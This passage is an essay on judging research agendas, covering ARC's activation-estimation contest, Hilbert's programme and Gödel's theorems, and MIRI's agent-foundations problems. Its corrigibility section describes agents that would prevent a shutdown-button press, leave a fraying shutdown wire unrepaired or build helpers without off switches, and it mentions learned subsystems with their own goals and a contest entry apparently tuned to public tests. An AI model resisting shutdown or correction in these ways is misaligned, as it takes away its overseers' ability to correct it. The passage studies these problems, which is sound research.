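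The better published entries mostly improved on sampling by choosing inputs more cleverly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs and scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. Another team used cumulants to predict part of the sampling error and subtract it, which improved its results about 2.4-fold.

The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" makes Nygaard's entry hard to classify. ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method is whether it avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, and the entry passes because its inputs aren't random. But it still assumes that the inputs it checks represent all the others, which is what ARC wants to avoid. ARC warned that the rough test wasn't entirely correct, and by its fuller description this entry is a kind of sampling.

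The top entries on the leaderboard were also unpublished. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that their errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entry, and that nobody had explained how they worked. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant noticed that one entry used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public test networks but exactly the same amount on every private one. That entry may have been tailored to the public networks, a risk the organisers guarded against by also scoring entries on private ones.

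None of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the highest cumulant order. This ratio was 4/256, or 1/64, in their four-layer experiments, but 32/256, or 1/8, in the contest's first phase. For third-order cumulants, the conjectured limit on the error is therefore 8³ = 512 times larger in the contest. ARC already knew that its methods broke down at greater depths.

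But ARC's prediction was about the best possible methods, and ARC had hoped that contestants would find better ones than its own. The first phase is fairly weak evidence against the prediction, because a good method may exist even if nobody found it in a few weeks.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This brought the ratio of depth to width back to 1/64. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. If sampling wins even on these networks, ARC should lower its confidence more than it did after the first phase. A win for cumulant methods would show that they can work with 16 layers, at least when the network is this wide.

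The contest can't show whether ARC's methods will work on trained networks, because all its networks are random. It also scores estimates of ordinary averages, which sampling handles well, rather than estimates of the rare events that matter most to ARC.

### What is still undefined

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, lists the pieces the plan needs. As of June 2026, they were at very different stages.

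| What the plan needs | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network | Several random cases solved, but no clear definition of "mechanistic" |
| A way to find structure during training and give it to the estimator | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world data | Very little work so far, but now a series of bounded technical questions |
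| A mathematical function that scores how good an AI's behaviour is | Little recent work; the author thinks it the most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly on hold, and nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture |

The last three are deferred subproblems, but only the one about real-world data has clearly become easier since it was deferred. The author can't "even begin to articulate" how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. In 2024 ARC considered it the most promising way to use explanations for ELK. ELK, the problem ARC started with in 2021, therefore depends largely on work that is now optional and on hold. ARC may have been right to change direction, but a donor who gave money for ELK would want to know about the change.

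The second row of the table is the most urgent because the inductive step depends on it, but it is also difficult to test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that when an estimate is wrong, some explanation would correct it, so one can blame any failure on an explanation that nobody has found yet. ARC's account suggests a fairer test, which is whether researchers can find simple examples whose structure they fully understand. ARC argues that finding them would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag", but gives no date by which that failure should count.

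ARC tried to avoid defining "mechanistic". The squared errors of random sampling after one run, two runs, three runs and so on add up to a total proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to make the total finite. It could then have told AI systems to look for estimators with a finite total, a purely formal property, and hoped that these would often be mechanistic.

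In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The counterexample makes the main conjecture very likely false, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle. By Dennett's test this was a good subproblem, because it was narrower than defining "mechanistic" and precise enough for someone to settle. The answer ruled out one way to avoid defining the term, but ARC still doesn't have a definition.

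The work had taken about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they started. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving a formal problem like this. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, which most of its deferred subproblems need because nobody has yet stated them precisely enough to give to an AI.

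## Asking whether the goal can be reached: Hilbert's programme

ARC lost about a person-year to a conjecture that turned out to be false. David Hilbert, who declined to work on Fermat's last theorem because he thought he would probably fail, spent most of the 1920s working with colleagues in Göttingen towards a goal that turned out to be impossible. Their subproblems were precise, they tackled the easiest first, and they had chosen a stopping point in advance. But they mostly assumed the goal could be reached. A person judging an agenda should also check whether its goal can be reached, by spending real effort trying to prove it impossible.

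### From geometry to rows of strokes

Hilbert's programme was about three properties of a set of axioms. Axioms are *consistent* if a statement and its negation never both follow from them. They are *complete* if, for every statement in their language, either the statement or its negation follows from them. They are *decidable* if a mechanical method can tell, for any statement, whether it follows from them. Consistency mattered most, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

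In the 1890s Hilbert showed that geometry is consistent if the theory of the real numbers is. He treated each point as a pair of real numbers and each line as an equation, so any contradiction in geometry would also be a contradiction about real numbers. The natural next step was to build the real numbers from whole numbers, so that everything rested on arithmetic. But the favoured construction, by Richard Dedekind, also needed assumptions about sets, and similar assumptions had led to paradoxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert realised that he needed a direct proof of consistency, one that didn't rely on another theory. In 1900 he made finding such a proof the second of his 23 problems.

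In 1921 he proposed that the chain stop at what he called *finitary* reasoning, which deals only with finite rows of signs that a person can survey completely. For example, joining 11 to 111 gives the same row of strokes as joining 111 to 11. A formal proof is also a finite row of signs, even when it is about infinite sets. So to say that some axioms are consistent is to say that no row of signs is a correct derivation of 0 ≠ 0 from them. Hilbert hoped to prove this by finitary reasoning alone, first for arithmetic, then for the real numbers and set theory. Such a proof would show that using infinite sets never leads to a contradiction, so he wouldn't have to defend the sets themselves.

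Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, objected that this would secure the consistency of mathematics but not its truth, leaving only "the bloodless ghost of analysis". This challenged the reduction, and Hilbert had a good answer by 1928. Suppose someone proves Fermat's last theorem in a system that uses infinite sets, but the theorem has a counterexample. Ordinary calculation would confirm the counterexample within the same system, which would then contain a contradiction. So if the system is consistent, the theorem is true. The same argument works for any statement that people can check one number at a time.

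### Subproblems that seemed to be closing

Hilbert's lecture notes from 1922–23 list eight stages, from simple logic up to set theory. He and his assistant Paul Bernays had already finished the first, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They gave each statement the value 1 for true or 0 for false. The axioms always have the value 1, and the rule of inference never leads from 1s to a 0. Since a statement and its negation can't both have the value 1, nobody can derive both.

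For simple arithmetic without the words "all" and "there is", they imagined that someone had derived 0 ≠ 0. They showed how to replace every variable in the derivation with a number and work out every calculation, which leaves only numerical statements that anyone can check. All of these statements are correct, but 0 ≠ 0 is not, so the derivation can't exist.

Statements with "there is" were harder, because they can refer to infinitely many numbers. Hilbert proposed replacing "there is" with a symbol that stands for an example. Suppose a derivation goes from "13 is a prime above 10" to "there is a prime above 10", and e stands for that prime. The first value tried for e is 0, which makes the step "if 13 is a prime above 10, so is e" false. But the step contains a number that works, 13, and setting e to 13 makes the step true. As Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, this is easy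 with one such symbol but becomes extremely complex when the symbols are nested. Correcting one value can make another wrong, so someone has to prove that the corrections eventually stop.

Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert's, claimed to have done this for a version of analysis (the theory of the real numbers) in his 1924 dissertation. Zach (2001), in *The Practice of Finitism*, reconstructed what happened next from lecture notes and letters. Hilbert wrote that Ackermann had solved the problem in the most general case. But a footnote Ackermann added just before publication severely restricted the system, and his proof was also wrong.

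In 1925 John von Neumann wrote a correct proof, published in 1927, for a system without induction. Induction, without which little arithmetic can be proved, is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

Ackermann kept trying to prove the result for analysis. In March 1926 he told Bernays that he could reduce the problem to a theorem about whole numbers, but that this theorem seemed "equally hard as the problem itself". He also devised a second proof for arithmetic, which he never published. Bernays checked it in 1927 and thought it was correct.

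In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that Ackermann and von Neumann had established the consistency of arithmetic. He said the only step left for analysis was to prove "an elementary finiteness theorem that is purely arithmetical". This may well have been the theorem that Ackermann had found as hard as the whole problem.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel, a young logician in Vienna, was trying to advance Hilbert's programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in 1930 he tried to prove that analysis is consistent if arithmetic is. He needed to define, in the language of arithmetic, which arithmetical statements are true, and found that no such definition exists. But he could define which statements are provable, so truth and provability can't be the same thing. If everything provable is true, some truths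 can't be proved from the axioms.

He then found a proof that avoids the notion of truth and produces a particular unprovable statement. In outline:

1. Give each symbol a number, then code a row of symbols by using those numbers as powers of 2, 3, 5 and so on. In Gödel's own scheme, which Zach describes in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I'*, the sign f (for "the number after") is 3 and the sign 0 is 1. The expression f0, which is a name for the number 1, therefore has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Proofs have codes too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation that can be done inside arithmetic.
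2. Construct a statement G that is provably equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G".
3. Suppose G has a proof. A calculation in the system then confirms that it does, which proves the opposite of G, so the system is inconsistent. In a consistent system, therefore, G has no proof, which means that G is true.
4. Suppose the negation of G has a proof. The system then proves that some number is the code of a proof of G, although it also proves of 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number that it isn't. Gödel had to assume that this never happens. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser changed the statement slightly and needed only consistency.

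This is the first incompleteness theorem. The second comes from carrying out step 3 inside the system, which proves "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G, which step 3 ruled out.

The second theorem hurt Hilbert's programme because finitary reasoning was meant to be a small and especially safe part of arithmetic. If all of arithmetic isn't enough to prove arithmetic consistent, a part of it isn't either, and a consistency proof for set theory is further out of reach. Nobody had wanted a system to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

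Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had discovered the second. Gödel had submitted a paper containing it three days earlier.

The theorems also exposed the mistake in Ackermann's second proof. Bernays, a sympathetic expert, had checked the proof repeatedly over four years without finding it. Once people knew from the theorems that something had to be wrong, von Neumann found a gap within months, by March 1931, though Bernays was still puzzled in April.

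### What the theorems rule out

| Part of the goal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Axioms that settle every mathematical question | Impossible by the first theorem, if the axioms are consistent, include basic arithmetic and can be recognised mechanically |
| A finitary proof that those axioms are consistent | Impossible by the second theorem, if arithmetic contains all finitary methods |
| A mechanical method for deciding what follows from axioms | Impossible in general, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 |
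| Axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics | Achieved, since standard set theory is more than enough |

The "if" in the second row matters because Gödel, in his 1931 paper, left open the possibility of finitary methods that go beyond the system, and Bernays at first agreed. Since about 1934, nearly everyone has accepted that arithmetic contains all the methods that Hilbert's school called finitary.

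The theorems don't apply to every interesting theory. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski later proved the same for an elementary version of Euclidean geometry, which is roughly where Hilbert's chain began.

### What a careful judge could have seen in 1928

In 1906, Henri Poincaré objected that Hilbert's first sketch of a consistency proof was circular because it used induction to defend induction. Hilbert later replied, in effect, that there are two kinds of induction, a simple one for reasoning about rows of signs and a much stronger one among the axioms. This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves open whether the simple kind is strong enough to prove the axioms consistent.

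Someone judging the programme with Poincaré's question in mind would have noticed that the proofs had trouble with induction. Von Neumann's proof left it out. Ackermann's first proof covered it but was doubtful, and he hadn't published his second. In 1929 Bernays went back to another attempt, which the group called the "unsuccessful" proof, and thought he could repair it but probably not extend it to induction.

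L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected any reasoning that treats an infinite collection as finished, suggested in a 1928 lecture in Vienna that nobody could completely formalise mathematics. The lecture apparently impressed Gödel. That year Bernays and Tarski discussed whether set theory might be incomplete, and von Neumann thought that mathematics might not be decidable. These were only suspicions, but they came from people who understood the programme well, two of whom were working on it.

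This evidence would have justified asking Hilbert to write down the one remaining theorem and explain why it was easier than the original problem. Ackermann had already told Bernays that it didn't seem easier. The evidence would also have justified paying someone to look for an obstacle. Gödel found one, without looking for it, within about a year of finishing his dissertation. I don't think the evidence would have justified abandoning the programme, because Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem also had a gap, and he repaired it.

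### What people salvaged

Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936. He showed how to simplify any supposed derivation of a contradiction step by step, with a measure of complexity that falls each time. The process ends in a kind of derivation that clearly can't prove a contradiction.

The measure in Gentzen's proof is an ordinal, a kind of number that continues past the whole numbers. Ackermann had used a simple measure of this type in 1924. A pair of whole numbers, such as (2, 5), shows how such a measure works. Each step either lowers the second number or lowers the first and replaces the second with any number at all. You could go from (2, 5) to (2, 4) and then to (1, 1,000,000), but you can't go on forever, because the second number eventually runs out and the first can fall only twice. Mathematicians write the pair (n, m) as ω·n + m, where ω is the first ordinal after all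 the whole numbers. More complicated measures use ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, a series whose limit is called ε₀. Gentzen's proof needs the principle that no measure below ε₀ can fall forever. Arithmetic can prove this for the measures below any given ordinal smaller than ε₀, but not for all measures below ε₀ at once, so the proof goes beyond arithmetic.

This may not reassure someone who seriously doubts arithmetic. But Gentzen called the principle "indisputable", and the rest of his proof uses only very modest reasoning. Hilbert and Bernays had also accepted a weaker version of the principle in Ackermann's dissertation without complaint, so it is hard to say exactly where finitary reasoning ends. Later logicians extended the method to much stronger theories, using much larger ordinals. The logician Solomon Feferman thought these proofs meant less to outsiders as the ordinals became more complicated.

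Church and Turing's work was useful to far more people. You can show that a problem has a mechanical solution by producing a method that everyone recognises as mechanical, but proving that no such method exists requires an exact definition of a mechanical method. Turing provided one by describing an imaginary computing machine. Turing machines are now basic to computer science, and people can use them without caring about the foundations of mathematics.

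A third group of results shows how much of Hilbert's original goal is still achievable. In *reverse mathematics*, which Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson developed, logicians work out which axioms a theorem needs. One system they use, WKL₀, is strong enough to prove the Hahn–Banach theorem, an important result about infinite-dimensional spaces. But if WKL₀ proves a statement of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that…", where the rest can be checked by calculation, then so does a much weaker system that many logicians identify with finitary reasoning. For this part of mathematics, infinite sets are convenient but in principle dispensable, as Hilbert had hoped to show for all of mathematics. Simpson called such results "partial realizations" of Hilbert's programme. Feferman argued that similar reductions cover most, if not all, of the mathematics that scientists use.

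### Whether the programme really failed

Michael Detlefsen, a philosopher of mathematics, thought that Gödel's theorems don't defeat the programme. One of several arguments of his that Zach describes is that Hilbert only needed to justify the useful part of infinitary mathematics. Detlefsen excluded proofs too long for people to understand, because they play no role in actual mathematics. What remains might not contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. This argument was reasonable in 1986, but it is much less convincing now that Lean's community has certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

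Detlefsen also argued that Gödel had shown only that one particular formula is unprovable, and that other formulas might express consistency equally well. Rosser's work suggests a candidate, in which a derivation of a statement counts as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code leads to the statement's negation. Arithmetic can then easily prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, because 0 ≠ 1 has a derivation with a small code, and any derivation of 0 = 1 with a larger code doesn't count, even if one exists. But someone worried about contradictions wants to know that no derivation of 0 = 1 exists, and Zach thinks Hilbert would probably have rejected this definition of proof.

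Detlefsen's reply to a different objection is stronger. Some logicians hold that the first theorem alone defeats the programme, because infinitary mathematics proves simple statements about numbers that finitary mathematics can't. Detlefsen answered that Hilbert didn't need finitary proofs of all these statements, only that infinitary mathematics never contradict finitary mathematics. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection from the second theorem.

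Supporters of any refuted agenda are likely to restate its goal, and often they should. The people judging it then need to ask whether the new goal would still serve the original purpose. Simpson's partial results do, because they justify some uses of infinite sets, but Rosser's version of consistency doesn't, because it wouldn't reassure anyone who had doubts.

### Looking for an impossibility proof

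One way to start is to assume that the goal has been achieved and work out what follows. If Hilbert's school had found a finitary consistency proof for arithmetic, someone could have rewritten it as a proof within arithmetic, and by Gödel's second theorem arithmetic would then be inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues used a simpler argument of this kind to show that no program that reads its opponent's code can do best against every opponent.

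Searching for an impossibility proof can be worthwhile even when it will probably find nothing. Suppose a ten-year project has a 20% chance of aiming at something impossible, and nobody would otherwise find out before the end. If the goal is impossible, six months of searching at the start would find a proof half the time. The search then has a 10% chance of saving 9.5 years, so it saves 0.95 years on average and takes half a year. These numbers are made up, and the case is weaker if the project would have produced useful results anyway, as Hilbert's did. But even a failed search often shows which assumptions the goal depends on.

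The search only works on a precisely stated goal. Gödel could refute Hilbert's about nine years after Hilbert proposed it because "consistent" and "complete" had exact definitions. Hilbert never gave a general definition of "finitary", and much of the argument about his programme is still about what that term covers. The same precision made the programme productive, since Gentzen and Turing could each answer an exact question from it whatever happened to the rest. Nobody could extract such a question from "find the correct decision theory" as it stands.

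People can also give up too much in response to an impossibility proof. Church and Turing showed that no mechanical method can settle every question of logic, but the seL4 team still proved that one operating system kernel meets its specification. Someone who uses a theorem like Church and Turing's against an alignment agenda has to show that the agenda needs a method that works for every possible AI system, not just the ones people intend to build.

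## Counting problems opened and closed: agent foundations

Gödel's proof settled whether Hilbert's main goal could be reached. Most agendas never get such a proof, so a person judging them has to watch whether the open problems are running out. The simplest way is to keep a list that records each problem in its original wording, the date it was posed, and its status: closed, dropped, renamed or still open. Renaming needs the most care, because an old problem with a new name can look like one problem gone and another discovered.

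Agent foundations suits this check because MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit, wrote down its problems early and then worked on them for a decade.

### The fifteen problems of 2014

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein described three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. These are all-of subproblems, meaning that all of them must be solved, since failing at any one could be disastrous. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, one for each main research area. In 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

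Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered especially for alignment, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI. They argued only that solutions would make aligned systems easier to build, so their arrows meant that solving a problem should help.

MIRI's best argument for those arrows was about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a machine follows necessarily from the last and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but it is hard to design or trust a shortcut without knowing the full procedure it approximates. MIRI wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

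The agenda lists 15 questions, 14 labelled as technical problems and one as a philosophical problem. The last column is a judgement, and other people would fill it in differently.

| Problem in 2014 | What it asked | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Open |
| Ontology identification | How can an agent find the things its goals refer to in a new model of the world? | Open |
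| Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always finds the best available action? | Open |
| Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if a program did something it doesn't do? | Open |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate consistent beliefs about logic? | Closed in principle, 2016 |
| Logical priors | What probabilities should it start from? | Closed in principle, 2016 |
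| Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about a smarter one? | Open |
| Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another that reasons as it does? | Partly answered |
| Corrigibility | What reasoning would make an agent accept correction? | Partly answered |
| Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand without wanting to cause or prevent the switch? | Partly answered |
| Domesticity | How can people give an agent reason to have little impact? | No longer a heading by 2018 |
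| Multi-level world-models | How can an agent connect raw observations to larger objects? | Open |
| Ambiguity identification | Which questions about values does the training data leave unanswered? | No longer a heading by 2018 |
| Operator modelling | How can an agent work out what its operators want? | Open |
| Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? | No longer a heading by 2018 |

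### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI acts only after proving that its action is safe, and it is thinking of building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance, the successor wouldn't be more capable. It needs a general argument instead:

1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe.
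2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. So whatever it does will be safe.

The second step fails because of Löb's theorem, the 1955 result that also led the program to take the $5. For any statement X, a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic can prove X if it can prove "if X has a proof in T, then X is true". This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if X has a proof in T, then X is true".
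2. Make a new system, T′, by adding to T the axiom that X is false. T′ can then prove that X has no proof in T.
3. T′ is inconsistent exactly when T proves X. So in proving that X has no proof in T, T′ has proved its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that, by Gödel's theorem. So T′ is inconsistent, which means that T proves X.

Now let X be "opening this valve is safe". To accept the second step of its argument, the AI has to prove "if my successor proves that opening this valve is safe, then it is safe", and the same for every other action the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem it could then prove that all those actions are safe, including the deadly ones. An AI whose proofs are reliable therefore can't accept the step. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an AI can't even confirm that its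 own present reasoning is sound.

The AI could build a successor with a weaker proof system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation has to be weaker than the last, so an AI that starts ten levels above the weakest useful system can approve only ten generations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. They also gave two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions a less interesting workaround, which is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein considered the existing results partial solutions and kept the problem on their list.

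*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations because they rest on assumed probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that real agents would have to reason under uncertainty, but replied that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic logics. The objection looks stronger today, when leading AI systems don't prove that their actions are safe before taking them.

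But people still want programs to decide whether an AI may change itself, and a similar problem arises there. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", a program that accepts or rejects each update an AI proposes to itself. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current AI scores 0 on some task, and its proposed replacement runs a copy of the gate to predict the gate's decision. If the gate accepts the replacement, it scores 0, which is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, it scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

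Choosing at random doesn't fix the gate. With random choice, the gate can be right about scores on a test of limited length if the number of proposals is also limited, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls.

They acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953). Their theorem also allows a cautious gate that never accepts a bad update but sometimes rejects a good one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly modest, treating the Löbian obstacle as a real limit and requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

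Another option is to change the logic. Deriving Löb's theorem requires three assumptions: roughly, that a reasoner knows whatever it can prove, that it can draw conclusions from what it knows, and that it knows what it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it.

Meanwhile the theorem keeps causing new puzzles. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that sees a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent always goes along with such proofs, a misleading one can cause the action it predicts, as happened with the $5 bill. If the agent will defy them, it can run into the troll bridge problem instead. After 13 years there are several ways round the Löbian obstacle, but researchers haven't agreed on a solution.

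### Betting on mathematics

The work on logical uncertainty went much better. Finding the 87,653rd digit of π takes only calculation, with no new evidence about the world. Most people haven't done the calculation, so they ought to be unsure of the answer, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain of the digit too.

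By 2014 researchers had proposed several ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It turned out that no program could even approximate one of the most attractive, from Marcus Hutter and colleagues. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it wasn't yet clear which properties of such methods were desirable, or which were possible.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collected a dozen properties that people had wanted in a good reasoner. For example, her beliefs should become consistent in the long run. About 30% of the things she thinks 30% likely should turn out to be true. She should also expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones.

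They then treated probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a 50% probability. Each day, a theorem prover publishes a few more results, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

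Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for digit after digit. A trader who sold one share of each statement would collect 20 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. Those profits would grow without limit, so the market would fail the criterion. If no fast method can predict the digits, the prices have to approach 10 cents.

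A similar argument shows that prices settle down. If the price of some statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

The main theorem is that a program can meet the criterion. Each day the program combines the traders into a single firm and looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the unsettled statements turn out. Such prices exist because each trader must respond smoothly to price changes. The same requirement also makes some paradoxes less troublesome. For example, a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents ends up priced very close to 50 cents.

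A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains that the researchers designed the program only to be computable and impossible for efficient traders to exploit. The other ten of its 12 properties followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real, and critics can check the theorems whatever they think of MIRI.

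Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the method has serious limitations. It wastes computing power, it can't decide what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that is. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the idea to agents that choose between options, which partly addresses the second limitation.

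Logical induction also bears on the Löbian obstacle. If the reasoner supposes that next year it will give a statement a probability above 70%, then under that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of about 70% or more. It therefore trusts its own later beliefs without contradiction. This is weaker than trusting a different, smarter agent to act, so the obstacle stays on the list as partly answered.

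### An agent that lets people switch it off

MIRI researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it reasons as though its own design may be dangerously flawed, and so lets people correct it. They began with a toy version, the shutdown problem, in which an agent should stop when someone presses its shutdown button, without trying to cause or prevent the press.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) examines Stuart Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference*. Suppose an agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps working and 1 if someone presses its shutdown button. It has a strong reason to stop anyone from reaching the button. So its designers add a bonus of 99 whenever someone presses the button, and the agent then expects 100 either way.

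The agent now has no reason to keep people from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire to the button is fraying and a repair would lower the agent's score by one point, the agent will leave it alone. If it builds a helper and would score slightly higher by leaving out the shutdown button, it will leave it out. The paper concludes that none of the proposals it examines is satisfactory.

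A later approach makes the agent unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Say its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot waits and lets the person decide.

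The advantage disappears if the robot is sure of its plan, and it can reverse if the person makes mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein had raised a deeper objection in 2014, that an agent unsure about values may still resist changes to how it handles that uncertainty, even though its designers may have got that part wrong.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they wouldn't give anything up to change how long they run. He and colleagues tried this on very simple simulated agents. In 2025 Nayebi proposed an agent that ranks deferring to people and keeping the off switch working above its task. Nayebi proved that this agent behaves corrigibly in a version of the off-switch game, but someone would still have to train a real AI to have those priorities.

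The 2014 agenda asks readers to "imagine the chagrin" if people needed a mature theory of corrigibility in a few decades and the field were still as immature as it was then. The field has clearly advanced, because researchers now have precise models and theorems about them, but nobody yet has a general theory that engineers could use.

### The list in 2018

*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Scott Garrabrant first published as a series of posts in 2018, rearranged MIRI's problems under four headings. Decision theory kept its name. *Embedded world-models* absorbed naturalised induction, logical uncertainty, ontology identification and multi-level models. *Robust delegation* absorbed corrigibility, learning what people value and the Löbian obstacle, renamed the tiling problem. Demski and Garrabrant connected several of these problems by pointing out that a person building an AI, an AI building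 a successor and an agent that learns all have to trust something that may become smarter than they are.

*Subsystem alignment*, the fourth heading, was mostly new. It is about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. For example, a search for a good program may find one with its own goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others, developed this worry, and people who run experiments on neural networks now discuss it too. Subsystem alignment may be the part of MIRI's list that has most influenced other alignment researchers, though a simple tally would count it as a problem opened and not closed.

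Three of the 2014 problems no longer had headings of their own, but not all work on them had stopped. Other researchers continued to study low-impact agents, and in 2021 ARC took up the diamond-in-the-vault problem, which is closely related to ontology identification. A list that covers only MIRI's papers would omit this work.

### What outsiders thought

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, arranged the most careful outside review. In 2016 it asked academics and its own technical advisers to assess three recent MIRI papers, and it published anonymized reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000 even though it thought that MIRI had made limited progress and that other research was more likely to reduce the risks from AI.

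Specialists can judge from three papers how difficult and original the theorems are, but they are much less able to judge whether the theorems will matter to AI systems that nobody has built. The review also came just too early to include *Logical Induction*, which appeared that September. A year later Open Philanthropy, which had been sceptical, awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed that paper very favourably.

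In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published a personal assessment of MIRI's work, not a blind review. He doubted that MIRI's theories would apply to the AI systems people were likely to build, and noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI strongly supported the work. He thought training AI systems to learn from people was more promising. But he thought MIRI's work deserved some support, because its researchers were thoughtful and he might be wrong.

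Soares replied that Dewey had misunderstood how the work was supposed to help. MIRI hoped to make researchers less confused about how capable systems reason, which should help them with many problems at once, including some nobody has thought of yet. It didn't expect engineers to install a finished decision theory in an AI.

### Removing confusion

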